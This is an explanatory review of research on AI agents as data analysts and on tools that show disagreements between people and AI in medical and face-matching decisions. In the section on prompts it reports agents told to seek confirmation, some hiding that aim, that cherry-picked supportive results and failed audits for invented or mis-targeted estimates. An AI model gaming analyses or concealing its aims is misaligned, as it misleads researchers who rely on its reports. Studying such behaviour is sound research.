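Both answers are correct. Dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price, so its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of share volume plus that of price. The gap of 10.7 points implies that the price rose by about 10.7% a year, so people were trading fewer shares at higher prices. The disagreement is about what "volume" means, so more data would not settle it. Whoever asked the question has to say which measure they wanted.

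Someone who ran only OpenAI's Codex agents could have missed the problem, because the agents broadly agreed that volume was falling. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 Codex agents, 34 counted shares, and the middle half of their estimates spanned only 1.7 points. The one agent that used dollars found growth of 5.8%.

The other questions show that tracing does not always work this well.

| What the agents measured | Median change per year | Span of the middle half (points) | Fork that explained most | Variance explained |
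|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | +5.8% | 10.7 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.2% | 0.4 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.3% | 10.3 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | +3.1% | 0.5 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.1% | 2.4 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
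| Realised spread (a measure of trading costs) | +4.8% | 5.3 | How to weight trades | 14% |

A fork can also explain most of the variation between estimates when that variation hardly matters. The choice between logarithms and raw values accounts for 88% of the variance in the agents' estimates for the quoted spread, but almost every agent found a fall of about 6% a year. Their estimates for the realised spread varied much more, and no single fork explained much of that variation.

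The red-card data are a harder case. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) mapped the forks in 204 AI analyses and 19 human ones by reading the code. It found 17 forks that at least a quarter of the analyses reached and that divided them meaningfully. Among the AI analyses, the method of calculating standard errors influenced the verdict most. Standard errors measure uncertainty, so changing the method can make a result lose significance without changing the odds ratio. In analyses held back from the fitting, the 17 forks predicted about 26% of the variation in verdicts but only 3% of the variation in log odds ratios.

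Tracing has to start from the code, because written reports leave a lot out. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the AI analyses' decisions and about 53% of the human teams' decisions from the written reports. Even detailed records may not be enough. In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. According to Balaji and colleagues, the factors the study identified explained 2.6% of the variance, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

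### Reviewing and copying

Gao and Xiao also tested whether agents would agree after seeing one another's work. Each agent received written reviews from other AI agents and could revise its analysis. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, the spread of estimates barely changed on any question. On the volume question, 41% of the agents moved towards the median and 40% moved away from it.

Each agent then saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that ended up using the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%. On market efficiency, 71% of the agents that had used autocorrelation, a standard measure, switched to the variance ratio, which the top-rated reports used.

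The agents' answers to the volume question suggest that this was imitation. After seeing the reports, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If 90 agents had started with dollars, the proportion counting shares would have risen from 40% to about 65%, and the group would still have disagreed about whether volume had grown or declined. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the switches. Someone who read only the final reports on market efficiency could mistake this copying for independent confirmation.

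### What the prompt changes

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied the instructions as well as the model. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and US election surveys that include questions about television news. They told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so misunderstandings like the one over volume could not arise. A separate AI auditor checked the full record of each run for problems such as invented results or estimating the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

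The agents worked under five different prompts.

| Prompt | Instruction to the agent | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | No view on the hypothesis | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and present the most supportive defensible result | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | The same, but maximise support by any means and keep this aim out of the report | 57% |

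Agents given the strongest confirmation-seeking prompt supported the hypothesis more often than agents given the negative prompt, by 34 percentage points on the election data and 66 on the programming trial. These gaps mostly reflect instructions to cherry-pick. The negative and positive prompts, which gave the agent an opinion but did not tell it to search for support, produced only modest differences.

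The audit narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models whose work it was checking, so it may have overlooked some of the same problems they did. But it had access to every specification an agent had tried, whereas a journal reader usually sees only the final report, where one favourable specification may look reasonable.

Prompts can also change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration question and data from Breznau's study to two newer agents, Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT 5.5). With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When they told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20 runs. Yet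 the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, a change that could be due to chance.

The difference seems to come from how Claude Code turned estimates into a verdict. With the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring significant negative effects on at least four of six outcomes. With the confirmation-seeking prompt, only 2 of 20 did. Codex's verdicts changed much less, from 3 supportive to 5, so other agents may not react as Claude Code did. A fair comparison therefore requires applying one decision rule to all the estimates as well as reading each analyst's own verdict.

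The evidence on whether people's opinions affect their results is mixed. Silberzahn and colleagues found no clear link, but George Borjas and Breznau later reanalyzed the immigration study and found that researchers' views on immigration were associated with their methods and results. In Alizadeh's comparison, the teams most opposed to immigration produced slightly more negative estimates on average than neutral teams, but 2 of 24 teams in each group declared support for the hypothesis. Telling the AI agents that they held anti-immigration views had no detectable effect on their average estimates.

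### Do agents explore fewer forks than people?

Gao and Xiao report that their agents disagreed over a narrower range of choices than human analysts do. All 150 agents fitted a trend line with ordinary least squares, the most common kind of regression, and none used the relative-change approach that 58% of Menkveld's human teams chose.

This is weak evidence, because Menkveld's teams analysed European stock-index futures, while the agents analysed an American fund. The instructions may also have mattered. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that they asked for an average change per year, which encourages an analyst to fit a trend line.

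Alizadeh and colleagues made a fairer comparison because the human teams and agents tested the same hypothesis on the same data. They compared 20 runs of each agent with a random sample of 20 of the 73 human teams. Claude Code produced an average of 53 specifications per run, about three times as many as Codex or a typical human team. The table gives the percentage of teams or runs that used each option at least once.

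| Option | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 13 countries in an earlier published study | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Eastern European countries | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All available countries | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Multilevel models of countries and years | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| Change in immigration as the measure | 10% | 60% | 40% |

The agents explored less than people on some forks and more on others. Each team or run accounts for 5 points in the table, so most of the gaps are small. The clearest difference is in the last row, where 12 Claude Code runs and 8 Codex runs used an option that only 2 human teams tried.

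Codex's analyses were much more alike than those of the human teams or Claude Code. Alizadeh and colleagues measured how much any two specifications overlapped, where 1 means identical choices, and the median was 0.70 among Codex's specifications and about 0.45 among the human teams' and among Claude Code's. They conclude that Codex matched the diversity of the human teams, but this is true mainly of the number of specifications.

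Two other comparisons used shared data. When Balaji and colleagues added 19 human red-card analyses to the 204 by AI, the map of forks did not change much. But only 19 analyses were human, and some of the AI agents had instructions to try as many specifications as possible. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) compared how language models and people reanalyzed the same studies, and found generally similar ranges of estimates.

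The evidence from shared data therefore does not support the general claim that AI explores fewer forks. There is more support for the narrower claim that repeated runs of one model can share a strong preference that another model lacks. On market efficiency, 87% of Gao and Xiao's Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. Running several models is a better way to find forks than running one model many times.

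### Remembering the published answer

The red-card study is famous, and in Bertran's pilot runs some agents recalled its published findings instead of analysing the data.

This complicates a direct comparison by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They asked Codex, running GPT-5.2, to rate from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes) whether players with darker skin received more red cards. Three data scientists scored the 29 original human reports on the same scale. 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the AI analyses scored above 50, which counted as a yes. The AI scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread.

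The gap of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 29 human reports and 100 AI runs, its 95% interval is roughly −7 to 27 points. The scoring also differed, because the AI rated its own conclusion while the data scientists rated other people's. Rewolinski and colleagues also altered every AI run, for example by adding irrelevant columns, scrambling the column names or telling the agent that the answer was probably no. The 86% therefore doesn't measure how often Codex would answer yes without such changes.

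To help separate memory from analysis, Rewolinski and colleagues also shuffled each column of the data independently, which destroyed any relationship between skin tone and red cards, and ran the agent again. An agent that only repeated the published answer would have answered yes for both versions. On the red-card data, the agent's answers for the real and shuffled versions overlapped very little, so memory alone cannot explain the 86%. Memory could still have influenced which analysis the agent chose, or tipped a borderline result towards yes.

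The agent also sometimes gave a strong yes on shuffled versions of the study's 11 datasets, where no relationship existed. In some of these runs, it had tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest *p*-value, which people also do.

Another precaution is to use data that the model is unlikely to have seen. Bertran and colleagues chose the programming trial partly because it was recent, and reversed the direction of the original hypothesis. Agents still disagreed widely on it, so the spread is not confined to well-known data. This precaution is impossible when the aim is to check published papers. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) tested claims from 306 finance papers and reports that it could not distinguish recall of a paper from independent analysis. Alizadeh's agents had web access while they worked on the immigration question, so they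 could also have looked up the human teams' results.

### Reproducing published results

Trying to reproduce a published result is a different task, because the analyst follows someone else's choices and there is a known answer. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. At one-day events in 2024, each team received a published social science study with its data and original code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose extra checks.

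Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned each team to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or with ChatGPT in the lead. Members of the AI-led teams had to pass everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, data or code themselves. The AI-led arm only approximates AI working alone, because people still wrote the prompts and ran code on their own computers when ChatGPT failed to run it.

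| | Without AI | With ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good extra checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Teams with ChatGPT were no better at reproducing results than teams without it, but 94% of the teams without it succeeded, so there was little room for improvement. Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors (those that could affect a study's claims) as teams with ChatGPT, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = .006). The assisted teams found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance.

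The trial doesn't show why the assisted teams missed more major errors. In later focus groups, they said they gave ChatGPT small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and made the main decisions themselves. Prompting may have left them less time to read the code closely. Teams that used the statistical program Stata without AI found the most major errors, so the advantage of working without AI may depend partly on the software.

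The 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and had to try ChatGPT's built-in Python tool first, although the original studies used Stata or R. In Alizadeh's 2026 tests, Claude Code and Codex had the original code for one study and reproduced all 72 coefficients. The only mismatch was a significance marker that appears to be a misprint in the paper. Gao and Xiao's agents reproduced the main estimates of ten papers from a management journal. Gao and Xiao selected only papers whose data and code made reproduction possible, but Brodeur's organisers had also confirmed in advance that their chosen results could be reproduced.

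Agents still struggle when the code is missing. In Alizadeh's tests, agents working from a description of the methods almost never matched the published figures exactly, though Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of coefficients and Codex for 78%. Much of the shortfall came from choices not described in the paper, such as how to code people who didn't report their income. *Code availability is not enough* (2026) found something similar when it tried to recreate 25 of the red-card analyses from structured descriptions. Its odds ratios were close to most teams' results, but six were noticeably further off, two of them because of errors in the generated code.

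Details missing from a written method do not always affect the result much. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one red-card team's documented method and let them fill in the rest, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own.

Once agents can reproduce an analysis, they can rerun it with other defensible choices. Gao and Xiao did this for the ten papers in their study, producing 1,755 specifications at a median cost of $56 per paper. In nine of the ten papers, the main effect had the same direction as published in most specifications, but its statistical significance was much less stable. In one paper, the published conclusion held in 58% of specifications that used the original definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used an alternative. A human expert still has to judge whether the alternative definition is sensible.

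None of these 2026 studies repeats the comparison on finding major errors in someone else's work, where people had the clearest advantage. The closest evidence comes from Gao and Xiao's system, in which one AI agent reviews code that another has written. The reviewing agents found five problems serious enough to stop the analysis and about 40 other major ones. One was an invalid procedure that the coding agent had labelled a randomisation test and that would have produced plausible numbers. But these errors were in newly written AI code, and Gao and Xiao could not measure how many the reviewing agents missed because they had no list of known errors.

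## Tools that show people the disagreement

Most hybrids show people the AI's answer and leave them to work out how it differs from their own. Some newer tools record both answers and point out the difference. This could help people focus on the cases where they are most likely to be wrong, but only if the two answers are independent and somebody can tell which one to believe.

Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient has pneumonia, while an AI system given the same record suggests a blood clot in the lung. A tool for showing people this disagreement needs five parts.

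| Part | What it does here | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Locked human answer | Records "pneumonia" before the doctor sees the AI's answer | The doctor already has a hint of the AI's answer, or guesses carelessly because a second chance is coming |
| Separate AI answer | Analyses the record without the doctor's diagnosis | The AI receives the doctor's diagnosis and repeats it |
| Comparison | Shows that the two diagnoses differ | It mistakes two names for one disease for a disagreement |
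| Explanation | Sets out the findings for and against each diagnosis | It is persuasive but wrong |
| Rule for settling it | Lets the doctor choose, or calls in a colleague | Whoever decides cannot tell which answer is right |

Comparisons also cannot reveal mistakes that both sides make. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, there were 60 of these.

### A trial with doctors and GPT-4

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a tool with most of these parts in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). They suspected that the ordinary chat interface partly explained why the doctors in Goh's trial had scored so far below GPT-4 alone. They wrote standing instructions for GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the doctor's, and then discuss the case. The comparison was a table listing each possible diagnosis, whether it came from the doctor, the AI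 or both, and the main evidence for and against it.

Seventy US doctors, 39 of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six of the written cases from Goh's trial. The researchers randomly assigned each session of up to five doctors to an AI-first or AI-second group. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group saw the AI's analysis before writing their answers, and could then ask for the comparison. The 43 doctors in the AI-second group wrote their answers first and pasted them into the tool with the case. They then saw the AI's analysis and the comparison, and could revise their answers.

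| | Cases scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
| Doctors with AI second | 146 | 82% |
| Doctors with AI first | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

Doctors in the AI-first group scored an estimated 9.9 points higher than those using conventional resources (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15), and doctors in the AI-second group scored 6.8 points higher (4.0 to 9.6). The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Doctors with AI did not score significantly differently from the AI alone, so the trial found no sign of complementarity, but the AI's average came from only five responses to each case. (The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median of 89.5%.)

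The trial had no separate control group. The 75% is the average of the AI-second doctors' first answers, so their gain of about 7 points includes whatever they would have gained from a second look without AI. They also knew they could revise their answers, which might have made them less careful the first time. That effect was probably not large, because doctors without AI in Goh's trial had only one chance to answer and scored a median of 74% on the same cases.

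The gains were larger for the final diagnosis and next steps, which were worth four of the 19 points. In the AI-second group, this part of the score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher on it than the AI-second group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI's conclusions may be more persuasive before a doctor has reached their own. If so, requiring doctors to record an answer before they see the AI's may reduce the benefit of its advice.

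### When the AI's answer follows the doctor's

GPT-4 had instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the doctor's. But in the AI-second group, it received the case and the doctor's answers together. The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs that the doctor's answers were influencing the AI's own analysis.

The researchers compared 29 cases from each group, all based on the same two vignettes. Each doctor listed three possible diagnoses, and the AI listed five. When the AI had received the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list included all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group in only 3% of cases. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

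The gap in diagnoses is very unlikely to be due to chance, though it comes from only two vignettes. The overlap does not show how much the AI's advice got worse, because the AI could have added the doctor's ideas to its list of five without changing its first choice.

Even modest copying can make a tool that looks for disagreements catch far fewer mistakes. Suppose a doctor is wrong on 30 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an AI is right on 80% of cases, with errors unrelated to the doctor's. Comparing their answers will flag 24 of the doctor's 30 mistakes. If the AI copies the doctor's answer in 30% of cases, its accuracy falls only from 80% to 77%, but the comparison flags only about 17 of the mistakes. Someone who tested only the AI's accuracy could easily miss the problem.

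Copying can also make people too confident. In both groups, at least 96% of doctors said seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. For some doctors in the AI-second group, the AI may have been repeating their own ideas.

A developer could prevent this by sending the model only the case and storing its answer before sending the doctor's answer for comparison. Software could also check that the comparison appears, since GPT-4 left it out in 10% of AI-second cases. Factual mistakes are harder to catch automatically. In one case, the AI wrote that a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F had a fever, and corrected itself only when the doctor objected.

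### Did the comparison itself help?

The trial cannot separate the effect of showing doctors the disagreement from the effect of showing them AI advice, because no group received the AI's analysis without access to the comparison.

Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to the tool's design, because doctors in Goh's trial used ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases and gained only about 2 points. But the trials also differed in other ways. In Goh's trial, 32% of the doctors had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in Everett's. Goh's doctors also had to write their own prompts, while a facilitator showed Everett's doctors how to paste in the whole case. The standing instructions in Everett's trial also made GPT-4 produce roughly what the answer form required. Any of these differences could have raised scores even if the tool hadn't shown doctors a comparison.

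The results are weak evidence that the comparison was not essential. Doctors in the AI-first group had to ask for it, yet they scored at least as well as the AI-second group, who were supposed to get it automatically. A proper test would give every doctor the same AI analysis after they had committed to an answer, but show the comparison to only a random half of them.

### Advice only after a disagreement

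A simpler tool shows people the AI's answer only when it differs from theirs. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 people in Germany, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Each person judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's answer shown from the start, and 40 in which they answered first. In this last set, they saw the AI's answer only if it differed, and could then change their own answer.

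The published percentages imply the following errors per 1,000 decisions.

| Error | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

People did better with either kind of advice than with none, but the overall difference between the two kinds could be due to chance. With selective advice, people were right 93.2% of the time, less than one percentage point above the AI alone.

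Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) but makes people more likely to reject correct advice. When people saw the AI's answer only if it differed from their own, they switched to it 59% of the time when it was correct. When correct advice appeared from the start, people's answers matched it about 94% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable, because people with selective advice saw correct answers only on pairs they had already got wrong. As a share of all decisions, they rejected correct advice less often than people who saw advice from the start.

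The clearer disadvantage of selective advice was on pairs that the AI got wrong. People ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 28 of every 1,000 decisions, compared with 21 when they saw advice from the start. In 19 of those 28, they had made the same mistake as the AI, so the tool gave them no reason to look again.

Letting people ask for the AI's answer created a different problem, because they made mistakes on pairs where they did not ask and the AI would have been right. In an experiment with 80 people, participants asked on only 27% of pairs. When they asked, they tended to follow the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, they did no better than when the advice was always shown.

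Another 77 people always saw the AI's answer, and in half the trials they could also ask for a score showing how similar the faces were. Those who asked for the score were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think people asked for the answer when they were unsure and for the score when they already doubted the AI. None of the participants were chosen for experience in checking identities. The AI also made few mistakes, so the results for wrong advice are less certain.

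### Alerts in breast screening

Radiologists have used selective advice on a much larger scale. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use viewing software with AI. If a radiologist using it cleared a mammogram that the AI rated as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the suggestion.

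| Among 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist cleared it and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman returned for further tests | 541 |
| Doctors found breast cancer | 204 |

Alerts appeared for about one woman in 117, and radiologists accepted 48% of them. About 38% of the women who returned for tests after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with about 14% of all women recalled in the AI group. The 204 cancers found after accepted alerts made up 12% of all cancers found in that group.

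Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may overstate the effect, because for many of the women, the other radiologist was not using the AI and may have found the mammogram suspicious anyway. About 30% of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, so finding them may not have helped every woman.

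It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. A rejected alert did not lead to further tests, so this is another case of selective labels. Eisemann and colleagues planned to examine these cases after two to three years of follow-up, when cancers that the radiologists had dismissed might have been diagnosed.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the comparison group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups. But the study was not randomised, and some radiologists tended to use the AI software for mammograms that it had already labelled "normal". The researchers adjusted for this but could not rule out other differences between the groups.

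The radiologists' first answers were not fully independent of the AI, because those "normal" labels appeared in the list of cases before the radiologists opened the mammograms. A missing label was a hint that the AI had not cleared the case. The labels may also have affected how carefully radiologists read, so the higher detection rate is not a measure of the alerts alone.

### Asking someone else to decide

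A person who has just committed to an answer may not be the best judge of whether to change it. Berger and colleagues tested a hybrid confirmation tree, which accepts an answer if one person and the machine agree on it. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *m* the accuracy of the machine on yes-or-no questions, and suppose that their errors are unrelated. If both people would answer correctly, the final answer is right whatever the machine's answer is. If only one of them would, the final answer is right exactly when the machine is right. The accuracy of the tree is therefore

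*h*² + 2*h*(1 − *h*)*m*.

In a majority vote of three people, a third person replaces the machine, so *m* becomes *h*. The tree is more accurate than the vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a person.

The tree also needs fewer people than the vote. If *h* is 80% and *m* is 85%, the tree is right 91.2% of the time and uses an average of 1.29 people per case. The vote is right 89.6% of the time and uses an average of 2.32, assuming the third person votes only if the first two disagree.

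In this example, the tree also beats the machine, but in Berger's six datasets it beat the human vote every time and never the machine. The tree overrules the machine only when both people would disagree with the machine. This improves accuracy if two people who agree are more reliable than the machine. If their errors are unrelated, two people who are each 80% accurate can improve on a machine that is up to 94% accurate, but for two who are each 65% accurate, the limit is about 78%. These limits are lower if people tend to make the same mistakes, as they did in Berger's datasets.

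An organisation can also adjust the tree by changing the machine's cut-off. If the machine marks every scan as suspicious, only one person has to do the same for the patient to be recalled. If it marks none as suspicious, both people have to agree on a recall. Cut-offs between these extremes let a hospital choose how many false alarms to accept for each extra cancer found.

Berger's results come from existing answers, so the second person, unlike a real tie-breaker, did not know there was a disagreement to settle.

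### Disagreements that people settled in practice

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had people settle real disagreements between a human reader and an AI. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two British screening centres, and knew which women had developed cancer in the following 39 months. One arm used the decisions of the original two human readers. In the other, Google's mammography AI replaced the second reader. Pairs drawn from 22 specialists then reviewed the disagreements in both arms. At one centre, they also reviewed the cases that both readers had marked for recall.

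After this review, the arm with AI found 49.2% of the cancers and the arm with two human readers found 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that appeared after the screening. The arm with AI needed 53% more reviews but saved an estimated 40% of total reading time, assuming a review takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

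Before the review, the AI had seemed likely to find many cancers earlier. Of 371 cancers that doctors had found only after the original screening, the human reader or the AI flagged about 124, and the reviewers kept about 31 of these. Two human readers flagged about 51, and the reviewers kept about 21.

In total, the reviewers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Accepting every AI recall would have found more cancers, but it would also have sent many more healthy women for further tests.

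Some of the 93 decisions were reasonable on the evidence the reviewers had. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was for 84 of the women. The AI had marked only the wrong places for 36 of these women, and for another 20 it had marked both the cancer and areas that were not cancer. The AI did not use earlier mammograms, which reviewers had for 75% of the 93 women. A reviewer who saw no change since the last screening could sensibly have doubted the AI, even though it was right to flag the woman.

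A simulation of the same AI gave a much more encouraging result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated that replacing the second reader would increase cancer detection by 17.7%. When people made the final decisions in Warren's study, the detection rate rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, which could be due to chance. The two studies used different sets of mammograms, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. Still, the results of simulating a disagreement tool depend heavily on assumptions about how people will respond to the disagreement.

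### Explaining the AI's answer

The reviewers might have dismissed fewer of the AI's correct warnings if they had known why it flagged a mammogram. An explanation's format may affect whether it helps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients, using a short description and one or two scans for each patient.

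| What the radiologist saw | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI (points) | Accepted the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with brief reasons | 65% | 2.5 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

The last column gives ranges because the values depend on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong. For the ranked list, the AI's accuracy and the acceptance rate both refer to the AI's first choice. Compared with no AI, only the step-by-step format produced a gain that was unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2).

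The evidence is mixed for Spitzer and colleagues' argument that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw almost no explanation. The AI was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so those radiologists got better advice. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for this, but the advantage was no longer significant on cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. Those cases leave out many where AI help could have made the most difference.

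The ranked lists may have caused more trouble because five options look like a complete set, so people are less likely to think of a sixth. But the AI's first choice was wrong on only seven of the 20 cases in this format, and on four or five in the other formats, so a few unusual patients could have had a large effect. The same problem could affect Everett's tool, which also listed five diagnoses.

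None of these formats explained a disagreement, because the AI did not know the radiologist's answer. A doctor who suspects pneumonia in the breathless patient may learn little from a general argument for a blood clot. The doctor would find it more useful to know that both diagnoses fit the breathlessness and that the AI put more weight on a recent long flight. The doctor could then ask the patient about the flight or order a test that distinguishes between the two.

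### Which AI assessments are worth showing

A tool does not have to show a person every assessment. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) developed a way to decide which ones to show and tested it in an online experiment where people judged whether statements were true.

The method relies on one curve, *V*(*x*), which gives the chance that a person answers correctly after learning that the AI puts the probability of "true" at *x*. If the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, following the AI gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. When *V*(*x*) is lower than that, letting the AI decide is more accurate than asking the person.

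Suppose the AI gives half the statements a 50% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance. People who see these figures are right on 70% of the first group and 86% of the second, while the AI alone would be right on 50% and 90%. The most accurate arrangement gives the first group to these people and the second to the AI, and is right 80% of the time overall. If the same people judged every statement, they would average 78%, and the AI alone would average 70%.

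The experiment produced the same pattern. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident, and gave people the statements it was uncertain about along with its assessment. Showing them that assessment added almost nothing, because it contained little information when the AI was uncertain. But when people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's assessments improved accuracy, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well as an exact probability.

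People gave the AI's assessments too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. If this is also true of doctors, showing them how often they are wrong when they disagree with the AI may help more than publishing the AI's accuracy.

The researchers did not test tools that lock in a person's answer first. They estimate that collecting people's own judgements would add very little to the best policy if the AI can decide some cases alone. They also estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the model in the experiment, the best policy would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all. This estimate is for online fact-checking and may not apply to other tasks, such as diagnosis.

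## Should AI decision tools be required to show divergences?

Suppose a caseworker reads a disability claim and intends to approve it, but refuses it after seeing that an AI tool recommends refusal. The file will normally show that the tool recommended refusal and the caseworker refused, as if they had agreed from the start. Because nobody recorded the caseworker's first view, the claimant cannot cite it in an appeal and an auditor cannot count it. A law could require organisations that use AI for such decisions to record these disagreements and show them to the people affected by the decisions.

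### What the duty would cover

A precise version of the duty would require an organisation to record five things about a case:

- the person's unaided view and confidence, locked before the AI's answer appears,
- the AI's output, with the version of the system that produced it,
- the evidence that the person and the AI each had,
- the final decision,
- the reason for any override, which is a final decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.

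This version combines features of tools that researchers have tested, but no single author has proposed it. Four groups might see the record, for different reasons.

| Who | What they would see | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Both answers and where they differ, before the final decision | Think again, or ask a colleague |
| Affected person | The record of their own case, on request | Appeal |
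| Auditor | Individual records, without names where possible | Look for patterns and causes |
| Regulator | Totals, such as how often people switch to the AI's answer | Compare organisations and investigate outliers |

The duty could cover every case or only totals. Estimating totals from a random sample would be much cheaper for an office, but most claimants would then have no record of a first view to request.

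A duty to explain the AI's output is separate from a duty to show divergences. An office could tell a claimant exactly why the tool recommended refusing the claim, for example because of a gap in the medical records, without mentioning that the caseworker had been about to approve it. A log of overrides would also miss this disagreement, because the caseworker followed the tool. An office could also record both answers without anyone knowing how the tool reached its own.

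### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed general rules. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include stand-alone tools for uses such as hiring, credit and law enforcement, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, according to the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI laws. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret and override its output and stay aware of automation bias. None of the three articles requires overseers to form a view before seeing the output, or to record one.

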